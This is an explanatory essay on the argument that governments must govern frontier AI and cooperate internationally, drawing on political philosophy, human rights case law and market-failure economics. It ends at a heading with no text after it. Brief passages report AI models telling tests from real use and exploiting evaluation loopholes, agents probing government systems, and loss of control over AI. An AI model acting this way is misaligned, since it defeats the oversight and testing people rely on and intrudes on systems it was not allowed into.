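# Why governments are said to be responsible for governing advanced AI, and why doing so is said to need international cooperation

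## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Many people who want governments to govern advanced artificial intelligence make the same two-step argument. First, governments are responsible for their citizens' security, and advanced AI could endanger it, so governments cannot leave it to AI companies to shape the technology. Second, AI crosses borders, so no government can protect its citizens from it alone, and governments have to cooperate. A British prime minister made this argument in 2023, and the Secretary-General of the United Nations made it in 2026. Retired heads of state, researchers and newspaper editors have offered their own versions. Their wording is similar, but their proposals range from a public laboratory that tests new models to a treaty with licences and prohibitions.

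Most of these people have frontier AI in mind, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or programming. Business Standard's column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* gave as examples for 2026 the latest variants of Claude, GPT and Gemini, which are made by the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those variants will no longer count as frontier AI in a few years, because more capable models will have replaced them.

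Training and running such models takes compute, the specialised chips and data centres that do the calculations. Compute is expensive and has a physical location, under a particular government. A finished model, however, is a file of numbers (its parameters), which some developers publish. Anyone can then download, run and alter the resulting open-weight model. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of a 2026 scientific assessment.

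In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. If a company releases a model and fraudsters use it, the company keeps the revenue from its customers while the victims bear the loss. The same can happen between countries, when one country gains from a permissive policy and people elsewhere bear part of the risk. This is why the argument for international cooperation resembles the argument for government responsibility.

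### The premises and the conclusions

In full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions.

1. A government's first duty is the security of its citizens.
2. Advanced AI can seriously threaten that security.
3. No one other than the government can discharge this duty.

First conclusion: governments must have a role in shaping advanced AI.

4. Important risks from AI cross borders.
5. One state's measures cannot contain those risks.

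Second conclusion: governments must cooperate with one another on AI.

Premise 1 is a claim about political morality, which measurement cannot settle. Premises 2, 4 and 5 are claims about the world, which new evidence can strengthen or refute. Premise 3 is partly about ability (who has the information and the powers?) and partly about right (who may compel others in the public's name?). The first conclusion depends heavily on premise 3, because a government can sometimes meet a duty by leaving the work to others. It may have a duty to see that its people can eat, for example, and still leave food production to private businesses. Someone who thinks that AI companies, insurers or private auditors can keep the public safe will accept premises 1 and 2 and see no need for the state to do more than watch.

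The second step depends on premise 5 in the same way. A country can sometimes defend itself at home against a danger from abroad, as when it secures its own computers against foreign attackers. If "contain" means removing the risk entirely, premise 5 is almost certainly true but gives little support for cooperation, since national measures don't entirely remove the risks of smuggling or influenza either. If it means reducing the risk to an acceptable level, premise 5 does support cooperation, but it needs evidence about particular risks. The argument also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that cooperation is possible and would reduce the danger. If other states refuse to cooperate, or agree and then cheat, a government may be unable to protect its citizens either alone or by working with others.

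Premise 2 covers several different dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, sorts them into malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons; malfunctions, from unreliability to a loss of human control over AI systems; and systemic risks, which are effects on whole societies, for instance on jobs or people's autonomy. The report finds documented harm in some of these areas and describes other risks as uncertain but possibly severe. There is little agreement about how large the dangers are. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years, a figure repeated in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to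 cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that President Donald Trump called the threat of human destruction "a HOAX" in September 2026. The argument doesn't depend on Hinton's figure, but it does require a serious threat of some kind, and Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. How much government action the argument can justify, however, depends on how large the threat is.

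### Sunak's speech of October 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, made the whole argument in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He named the threats as chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and, in the most extreme case, loss of control over a "super intelligence". He told his listeners not to lose sleep over losing control and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen, but he argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious if it did.

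Sunak then addressed who should act. He said that only the developers were testing the safety of their models, that even they did not always understand what the models could become capable of, and that competition gave them an incentive to build the best models as quickly as possible. These points show that somebody independent should check the companies, but that could in principle be an auditor or a university. His other two points were specifically about the state. He held that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". He gave no argument for the claim about legitimacy.

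Sunak concluded from this that government should have a limited role. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because he wanted to encourage innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead build the capacity to evaluate AI models itself. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute to test new types of AI for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Companies had voluntarily given Britain privileged access to their models, and he proposed no power to compel it. "A role for government" can therefore mean testing, as it did here, but it can also mean legislation, public funding or public ownership.

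Sunak argued for international cooperation in two sentences, saying that "AI does not respect borders" and so Britain could not do this alone. He gave no example of a risk crossing a border. The cooperation he wanted at first was as limited as the domestic role he proposed. He hoped that the summit, to which he had invited China, would agree on a first international statement about the nature of the risks, and he proposed a panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report, and the assessment by Bengio and colleagues is its second edition. In the longer term, Sunak wanted an international approach in which partner countries ensure that AI systems are safe before their release.

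### Other versions

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, start from premise 1 in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026): "A government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens." AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the statement of 27 March 2026 with them. The Elders' first conclusion is firmer than Sunak's because they want governments to regulate companies. They reject three excuses for holding back: that the technology moves too quickly, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. Sunak's reason for waiting, that lawmakers did not yet understand the technology, is similar to the excuse about speed.

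The Elders are much less explicit about the second step. They call AI "a shared global challenge" and give the United Nations "an essential role", but they do not explain why national regulation would fail without international cooperation. Besides weapons and political misinformation, their list of harms includes mass surveillance, discrimination and the water that data centres draw in drought-affected regions. Although these additions support the claim that AI threatens citizens, they make it harder to show that a single state cannot protect them alone. A state can usually limit the water use of data centres on its territory, for example, without other states' agreement.

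The link between a state's duty and its dependence on other states is clearest in a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) write that because some AI risks can cross borders, "governments may not be able to ensure the safety of their ..." without cooperation. They concede that local or national authorities can manage many AI issues, and they confine the security argument mainly to the use of AI for weapons such as engineered pathogens and to the loss of control over autonomous systems.

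Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a far more ambitious remedy than Sunak's. They want an international framework convention and, under it, a protocol on safety with four tiers of risk. AI systems with negligible global risk would need no international coordination. Developers and users of riskier systems would need a licence that meets common standards. Still riskier systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until adequate safety measures were available. Although their premise is only about what may happen, they argue that restrictions should be proportionate to risk, which they define as likelihood times severity, so a small chance of catastrophe can justify a heavy measure against the few systems that carry it. They also make a separate argument that a small and unrepresentative group of people in a few companies makes choices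 that affect the whole world, and has no mandate to do so. This objection is about who has the right to decide, so it would stand even if every state could protect its own citizens, and it can support international decision-making without premise 5.

CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, gives three reasons for premise 5. First, no country has a monopoly on AI development, so a developer in a country with lax rules can still endanger people in a country with strict ones. Second, some harms, such as large cyberattacks, are global by nature. Third, a government may hesitate to impose strict rules because it fears falling behind its rivals. The third reason depends on what governments are willing to do, and a government could in principle decide differently.

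By 2026 the argument had become standard at the United Nations. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, made both steps of it at a press conference on 16 September. As Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) paraphrased him, any government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, including from AI threats, and global coordination is also indispensable because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. In remarks in Geneva in July, published by the United Nations, he had given another reason for cooperation, that a patchwork of incompatible national rules raises costs and "protects no one". Taken literally, that is too strong, since a strict rule can protect the people who live under it even if the neighbouring country's rule is different. Guterres's practical demands have also become more definite. At the General Assembly in September he urged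 work towards a multilateral risk-management framework with independent oversight and, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, argued that individual countries could not be left to govern AI by themselves. He repeated the demand to the Security Council in November and added common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

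The argument is somewhat different for countries that import their AI. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), a South African opinion piece, starts from the position of most countries in Africa and the wider Global South, which use frontier models without producing them yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. Their governments have little direct power over the developers, who work under another state's laws, so the case for governing AI leads quickly to the case for international cooperation. The piece calls for UN leadership, though it grants that apocalyptic claims about AI remain unproven. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial from the United Arab Emirates, also argues that governments are responsible for governing AI and need to cooperate internationally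 to do so, but it doesn't ask for UN leadership.

Some leaders of AI companies agree, at least in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that safety standards could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". The Indian Express' *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* took up his remark after OpenAI's agents had probed government systems in the United States and Australia. Governments have also made the case jointly, as Finland, Norway and others did in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

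### Weak and strong readings

People who accept both conclusions can still disagree about nearly everything a government should do next, because each conclusion has a weak and a strong reading.

| Conclusion | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Governments must have a role | Public bodies test models, fund safety research or set basic duties, and companies still decide what to build and release | Companies need the state's permission to build or release certain models, or the state owns the laboratory |
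| Governments must cooperate | States share information, agree on methods of testing or align their own rules | A treaty binds states, inspectors check compliance, and an international body can forbid the most dangerous systems |

Sunak's immediate proposals fit the weak reading of both conclusions, while those of Cass-Beggs and colleagues fit the strong reading of both. The Elders fall in between, proposing binding rules at home and mainly dialogue abroad. One conclusion can also hold without the other, since a government can take a forceful role in shaping frontier AI without any agreement with other states. In June 2026, as the Business Standard columnist recounted, the United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals.

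The second conclusion calls for international cooperation, which is any arrangement in which states adjust their policies to one another, from sharing information to a treaty. Global governance, meaning rules or bodies above the state that claim authority over AI, is only one form of cooperation. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Two months later, according to The National, his government and nine others signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive AI technologies, infrastructure and supply chains. These positions are consistent, because a state can refuse any authority above itself and still make agreements with partners. However, the declaration is weak evidence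 that the United States accepts the second conclusion, since it is mostly about keeping the technology secure and only indirectly about keeping citizens safe from it.

The strong readings need premises beyond the five. Someone who argues from a public role to a licensing regime has to show that testing and disclosure would leave too much risk, that officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and that the safety gained is worth delaying or losing useful products. Someone who argues from cooperation to a world agency has to show that looser arrangements would fail, that inspectors could detect cheating, and that the agency would itself be accountable. A person can therefore accept the whole argument and still oppose both licences and a world agency. And even if a world agency is unworkable, that is no reason against two governments agreeing on how to test a model.

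## Why would a government owe its citizens protection from AI?

The Elders and Guterres both called protection a government's first responsibility, but neither said why. Political philosophers have offered reasons since the seventeenth century, and European judges have enforced a version of the duty since the 1990s. Nearly all of this thinking is older than frontier AI, and whether it applies there depends on what a government owes its citizens and how certain the danger has to be.

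### Obedience and protection

Thomas Hobbes published the classic argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government are a constant danger to one another, so they agree to obey a sovereign, either a monarch or an assembly, in order to be safe. Because safety is their reason for obeying, he wrote in chapter 21 that their obligation lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" to protect them.

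In chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, Hobbes wrote that the sovereign's duty is to secure "the safety of the people". By safety he meant both survival and the comforts that people earn by lawful work without endangering the commonwealth. A Hobbesian government's duty to guard against dangerous AI products would therefore also oblige it not to ban useful and harmless ones.

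The chapter also contains a precursor to premise 3, the claim that only the government can fulfil the duty. Hobbes held that a sovereign acts wrongly if he gives away the essential powers of government, such as judging disputes, raising money and deciding what the commonwealth needs, because "he that deserteth the means, deserteth the ends". In chapter 21 he added that if a sovereign grants a liberty that leaves him unable to provide for his subjects' safety, the grant is void unless he openly gives up the sovereignty itself. Hobbes did not object to leaving people alone, however. He thought subjects were free wherever the law set no rule, and he called unnecessary laws "traps for money". On this view a government may decide not to regulate AI companies, but it may not bind itself never to regulate them, whatever they build.

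Hobbes wrote that the law should provide for people who cannot work, because a sovereign should not leave them to the "uncertain charity" of private individuals. One could make the same objection to voluntary commitments, which are companies' public promises about safety that no law enforces.

Hobbes's theory makes it hard to hold a government to its duty, because his sovereign makes no promise to the subjects and answers for their safety to God alone. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) offers a better basis. It treats government as a trustee of the people, who give it power to preserve their lives, liberties and possessions and can take that power back if the government misuses it. Locke also held that the legislature, though supreme, does not have arbitrary power over people's lives and fortunes. On this view, a government could not use a threat from AI as a pretext for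 whatever it liked.

Locke also held that legislators cannot transfer the power to make laws, since the people delegated it only to them. This version of premise 3 is about who has the right to act, so it would hold even if a company were better at the job. But it covers only lawmaking, and a company that trains a model is not making law.

David Hume objected to social contract theories in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) on the grounds that hardly anyone has ever agreed to such a contract. That is true, but a government can have a duty to protect its citizens without one. Governments tax people, compel their obedience and forbid them to use force in their own defence except in emergencies. A government that does this owes people something in return, whether or not they consented.

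### What a minimal state would do

Robert Nozick based his theory of the state on a similar thought in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought a state may protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but that doing almost anything more violates somebody's rights. He imagined private protection agencies, one of which comes to dominate a territory and forbids outsiders to enforce their rights by methods it considers unreliable. This leaves the outsiders worse off, so the agency must compensate them, most naturally by protecting them too. Even people who cannot pay therefore get protection, because the agency has taken away their means of protecting themselves.

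Suppose someone believes an AI laboratory is about to release a model that will help terrorists make a pathogen. She is not allowed to break in and destroy the servers, and the police will stop her if she tries. By Nozick's reasoning, the state that stops her has to offer her some other protection.

Nozick opposed protecting adults from risks that they knowingly accept, so a minimal state would not stop someone from relying on a chatbot's bad investment advice, unless the seller had lied about the product. But even a minimal state must pursue criminals who kill a hospital patient by using AI to shut down the hospital's computers, because they have used force against someone who did not accept that risk.

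The developer is a harder case, because it attacked nobody and only created a risk that somebody else would. Nozick allowed the state to prohibit risky activities before they harm anyone. One reason was that no payment can make up for some injuries, especially death. Another was that people would live in fear of some acts even if they knew they would be compensated. He held that the state must compensate people whom the prohibition disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. A minimal state could therefore require a developer to test whether a model would help people make weapons, and could perhaps block the model's release.

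This reasoning justifies only limited regulation, though. If a company can pay for the damage it causes and victims can trace the damage to it, a supporter of the minimal state will prefer lawsuits to regulation. Rules in advance make most sense for harms too large for any company to pay for, and for harms that nobody can trace, which are more likely with open-weight models. Job losses, unequal access and the water data centres use give a minimal state no reason to act unless someone violates a right. Sunak's list of threats therefore fits this theory fairly well, but much of The Elders' agenda would need a different one.

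### The duty to protect in human rights law

Human rights treaties forbid states to kill people unlawfully. Judges have found that the treaties also impose a duty to protect, which requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm by third parties. This duty is best developed under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025), a state must have a framework of rules that protects life, and in some circumstances its authorities must also take practical measures against a particular danger.

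The leading case on practical measures is the European Court of Human Rights' 1998 decision in *Osman v. The United Kingdom*. A teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and eventually shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop Paget-Lewis. The Court held that a state breaches the duty if its authorities knew, or should have known, that someone else's crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person, and did not take reasonable steps that might have averted it. The judges rejected the British government's proposed standard of gross negligence as too rigid. But they also refused to impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police, who have to respect suspects' rights. They found no violation, because there was no decisive moment at which the police should have known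 that the family's lives were in immediate danger.

Most warnings about AI would fail this test. A forecast that some future model may help an unknown group kill unknown people doesn't specify a victim or a time. Even a quite specific threat can fail. In *Tagiyeva v. Azerbaijan* (2022), which the guide cites, an unknown attacker stabbed a writer to death several years after a fatwa against him, and the Court did not find that the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk. The *Osman* test would apply if, for example, an AI company told the police that a particular customer was using its model to plan a particular murder.

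The duty to have a framework of rules is more promising for those who want governments to regulate AI. In 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who lived beside it. An expert report had warned of this danger almost two years earlier. Turkey argued that the danger had not been immediate, that the report was in dispute, and that moving thousands of people or a whole waste site takes years of planning. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this defence in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) because it found that the officials responsible must have known about the risk. The court also set out what states owe people when any dangerous activity is carried out. Regulations must govern "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity" and compel those involved to take practical precautions. The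 public has a right to information, and there must be procedures for finding faults.

Many campaigners want something close to this for frontier AI, including licensing. The Court has also applied the duty to private activities, and it has extended similar reasoning to firearms, a technology in private hands. According to the guide, *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) concerned a student who killed people at his school after the police had not taken his gun away. His internet posts had contained no specific threats, but they had cast doubt on his fitness to own a gun. The Court held that firearms are so dangerous that a state must have effective safeguards against their misuse and apply them rigorously.

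To derive a legal duty to license AI from these judgments, someone would first have to show that developing or releasing a frontier model is a dangerous activity in the relevant sense. The Istanbul report identified a mechanism, gas building up with no means of escape, at a known place. Bengio and colleagues describe several mechanisms by which AI could cause deaths, but they call some of the most serious ones uncertain. Governments also have wide discretion over how they protect life. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a state that fails to apply one measure may still fulfil its duty by others, and Article 2 does not guarantee anyone absolute security. A government that tested models thoroughly and required companies to report accidents could plausibly argue that it had done enough without licensing them.

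The United Nations' standards are broader but less binding. In General Comment No. 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, told states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life from private people and companies. Due diligence requires reasonable effort, so a state can meet the standard even if harm occurs. A threat can be foreseeable long before it is immediate, so this standard covers more AI risks than the *Osman* test does. The Committee added that states should make sure companies on their territory do not foreseeably and directly endanger lives abroad. Its comments are authoritative interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states as a court's judgment would.

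The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, have three pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect people against abuses by businesses through policies, legislation, regulation and courts. The second is companies' own responsibility to respect human rights, and the third is remedies for victims. A company's promises therefore don't release the state from its duty. *Asserting the Right to Life (Article 2, ECHR)* (2019), which concerns the European Convention on Human Rights, similarly says that the liberal tradition preferred to let industry regulate itself until it became plain that this alone had not prevented violations.

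Lawyers and UN officials have begun to apply these duties to AI. The UN human rights office has concluded that states must regulate private actors throughout the industry, from developers to data brokers, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Sancin, at the University of Ljubljana, has introduced a set of studies on AI and states' obligations under the right to life, covering both the duty not to kill and the duty to protect. These applications are still arguments by analogy from older cases.

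### The American exception

In 1984 Randy DeShaney beat his four-year-old son Joshua so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had recorded signs of abuse for more than a year but left Joshua with his father. Joshua and his mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) the US Supreme Court rejected the claim six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the clause limits what the state itself may do and does not guarantee people a minimum level of safety from one another.

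On the facts, Joshua had a much stronger case than any potential victim of AI. Officials knew who he was, who threatened him and how. If the Constitution gave him no right to protection, it is very unlikely to give Americans a right to protection from a model that somebody may one day misuse.

The majority recognised an exception for people in the state's custody, such as prisoners, who cannot look after themselves because the state confines them. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that Joshua's situation was similar, because Wisconsin's child-protection service had led neighbours and doctors to report their suspicions and leave the matter to the county. His argument resembles Nozick's argument that whoever displaces other means of protection has to provide it. Rehnquist also observed that the state had not created the danger, and some lower courts have since allowed claims where officials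 did create one. A government agency that deployed an unsafe AI system could face such a claim, but an agency that merely failed to regulate a private laboratory probably could not.

*DeShaney* does not refute premise 1, because the judges were deciding what a court may order under one clause of the US Constitution. Rehnquist noted that the people of Wisconsin could create a duty of protection through ordinary legislation, and Congress can do the same for AI. But the decision shows that a government can owe its citizens protection as a matter of political morality even when no court will enforce that duty.

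The law is most demanding for governments that host few of the leading frontier AI developers. Most of those developers are in the United States and China, and the European Convention binds neither country. The United States has ratified the International Covenant, but declared that American courts cannot apply its main provisions directly. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

### A small share of a global danger

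In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that nothing it did about climate change would make a difference. A government with few AI developers might make the same argument about AI. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued the Dutch state for doing too little, and the Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It relied on Article 2 of the European Convention and on Article 8, which protects private and family life. Dutch emissions were well under 1 per cent of the world's total, but the Court held that every reduction helps to limit the damage and that each state is responsible for its own share, since otherwise every state could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

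The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 because its climate legislation had serious gaps and it had missed its own targets. It was enough that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, without proof that the women would have escaped it if Switzerland had acted. The court set a stricter test for the right to life under Article 2, which applies only if there is a serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat to a specific applicant's life, close in time. It did not decide whether the case met that test and ruled under Article 8 instead.

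The argument about shares applies most clearly to governments whose share is large. The United States could hardly claim that its contribution to the risks of frontier AI is negligible. Countries that supply chips or host data centres also have a share, and The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, included them in his call for such red lines. Many other countries only buy AI services. For them the useful question is how to protect their own people, which the argument about shares does not answer.

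Risks from AI also don't always add up as emissions do. Suppose that ten developers each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of a disastrous accident. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.6 per cent, and closing one laboratory lowers it to about 8.6 per cent. In this case a small country that controls one laboratory is in the same position as the Netherlands, because its contribution reduces the total risk. Suppose instead that the danger comes from a capability that any of the ten could soon develop and publish. If one country stops its developer, another developer publishes a few months later, so the restraint does little more than delay the danger.

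In the climate case, the Dutch court could also take its figure of 25 per cent from a range that scientists and governments had long accepted for developed countries. There is no comparable figure for AI safety, so a court could more easily find that a government had done nothing than that it had done too little. A campaign group also could not count on being allowed to sue over AI. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court let an association sue although the individual women could not, but in a 2025 pollution case against Italy it declined to extend this approach, as the London barristers of Blackstone Chambers have noted.

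### Can a government hand the job over?

People often state Premise 3 as the slogan that governments cannot abdicate responsibility for AI to private companies. Two philosophers have argued in detail that private bodies should not perform certain public functions even if they perform them well.

Alon Harel's argument, developed with Avihay Dorfman and in his book *Why Law Matters* (2014), starts from punishment. When a state imprisons someone, it condemns him in the name of the whole political community. Harel thinks only public officials can do this, because they work within a practice of deferring to the public's judgement rather than their own. Even if a company's guards treat prisoners just as well, the punishment they inflict is no longer the community's. Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2009, when it struck down a law that allowed a privately run prison.

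In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli argues that contractors who run welfare offices or prisons constantly use their own discretion to decide what other people are entitled to. In her view, such decisions bind people legitimately only if they come from institutions that can speak for all of them. When private organisations make these decisions on a large scale, she argues, people are again subject to the private will of others, which is the condition the state exists to end.

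Neither argument shows that a state must build AI itself. Writing software is not a public function that companies took over from the state, and nobody is condemned or denied a benefit when a laboratory trains a model. A critic could add that a legislature has not handed anything over if it debates AI and decides against new rules, because that is a public decision which a later legislature can reverse.

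Cordelli's argument does apply, however, to the way several AI companies now decide for themselves how much danger a model may pose before they withhold it. This is ordinary business if the danger falls only on the company and its customers, but if it falls on everyone else, the company is deciding what risk to impose on people who have no vote in the decision and no contract with the company. Drivers impose risks on strangers too, but the public sets the speed limit. By the same reasoning, a government can let private laboratories build models and private auditors test them, as long as public institutions decide how much risk to third parties is acceptable and keep the power to enforce that decision. Similarly, under the Guiding Principles, a state that contracts out services keeps its human rights obligations and must supervise the contractor.

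The claim that governments "cannot abdicate" is therefore defensible if it means that they must keep final authority over risks to the public. It leaves open who should do the testing, and it is compatible with very light regulation if the public has chosen that.

### What does the duty require when nobody agrees on the probability?

Nozick asked how small a probability of harming someone can be and still violate that person's rights, and found no satisfactory answer in the natural-rights tradition. The question is harder for AI because the probability itself is in dispute. Trump calls the risk a "hoax" and Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 per cent, and further calculation would not settle the disagreement because they are not interpreting the same evidence.

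The European Court of Human Rights has recently made it harder for governments to cite uncertainty as a reason for not protecting people. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned the illegal dumping and burning of waste in Campania, often by organised crime. Nobody could prove that the pollution had made a particular resident ill. As the legal blog Strasbourg Observers explains, the Court took a precautionary approach and held that the state had a duty to protect residents even though the effects on any individual were scientifically uncertain.

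*Cannavacciuolo* is a better precedent for some AI risks than for others. In Campania, the waste was real and officials had mapped the polluted towns, but it was uncertain what the waste had done to each person. AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks are similar because they are already happening and only their scale is unclear. But experts disagree about whether the hazard of losing control over advanced AI will ever exist, and the judges did not have to consider that kind of doubt.

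Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), combining the right to life with the precautionary principle. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that states are therefore already obliged to regulate AI to reduce its potential existential risk. Their argument is weakest on the principle's legal status. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined in 1998 to decide whether it was part of general international law, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction. The principle's best-known formulation, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is about the environment and covers only cost-effective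 measures.

Cost-effectiveness is a useful test here because people can apply it without first agreeing on the probability of a disaster. A measure is worth having if it costs less than the loss from the disaster, multiplied by the disaster's probability and by the proportion by which the measure would reduce that probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion and that a £100 million testing programme would make it a tenth less likely. The programme is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent, because a tenth of 0.1 per cent of £1 trillion is £100 million. A licensing regime that costs £10 billion, mostly in delayed products, and makes the catastrophe a fifth less likely is worth having only if the chance is above 5 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent should therefore support the testing and oppose the licensing, while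 someone who puts it at 10 per cent should support both.

The obvious objection is that real governments don't know how much harm a catastrophe would do or how much a measure would reduce its likelihood. Cass Sunstein raised a deeper one in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation has risks too. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, a rule that delays it may lead to deaths, and the state has a duty to prevent those too. Both objections are good reasons to doubt a confident case for heavy regulation. They are weaker objections to learning more about the risks, which costs little and can show that a danger is smaller than people feared.

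The European Court of Human Rights treats assessing a risk as part of the duty to prevent it, and judges a government by what it knew or ought to have known at the time. In the Istanbul case, the judges said that public authorities are often the only ones with enough knowledge to explain a disaster. With frontier AI, the companies mainly have that knowledge, so a government has to test models itself or require the companies to disclose what they find. A European government that examined the evidence on frontier AI and wrongly concluded that the risk was small would have a respectable defence, and a much stronger one than a government that had never examined the evidence.

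## Why not leave safety to the companies that build AI?

A government can keep final authority over AI and still choose to let companies handle safety themselves for now. President Trump came close to this position on 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch with the leaders of the largest American AI firms. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the Department of Justice and the FBI supplied regulation automatically, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who both attended, have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

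The main objection to self-policing is economic, and it doesn't assume that AI companies are careless or greedy. Economists say a market fails when individually sensible decisions produce too little of something, given its value to everyone affected, and safety is a plausible example.

### Why a well-meaning company may do too little

Much of the harm from an unsafe model is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the company, so the company pays the full cost of a safety measure but receives only part of the benefit. For example, a company might build a filter that stops a model from answering questions about dangerous pathogens. It pays to build the filter and loses some sales because the filter also blocks legitimate biologists, yet most of the people protected will never buy anything from the company. A purely commercial firm would weigh the filter's cost only against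 the harm the firm itself would suffer, through lawsuits or lost customers. A firm whose leaders also cared about public safety would do more, but they would be spending investors' money on other people's safety, and investors will accept only so much of that.

Competition discourages companies from delaying a release to make it safer. Suppose two companies are ready to release similar models and one waits three months to finish its tests. If customers move to the rival, the careful company loses business, and the public gains little because the rival's model is already in use. Both companies might prefer that both wait, but each might still release at once because it can't count on the other. Agreeing to wait would also be legally risky, since American antitrust law is hostile to competitors who agree to restrict what they produce. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust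 Shield* reports that this is why AI companies have asked Washington for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development.

Customers might still reward the careful company if they could recognise it, but they cannot easily tell from a safety report whether a company tested its model thoroughly or merely described its tests well. The thorough company therefore earns little extra for its testing. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains the same problem in the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell.

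Sometimes a company cannot be sure that its own model is safe. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Government review does not necessarily inform the public. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, urged Trump to publish a confidential, voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The framework was based on his executive order of 2 June.

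### How far lawsuits can correct the problem

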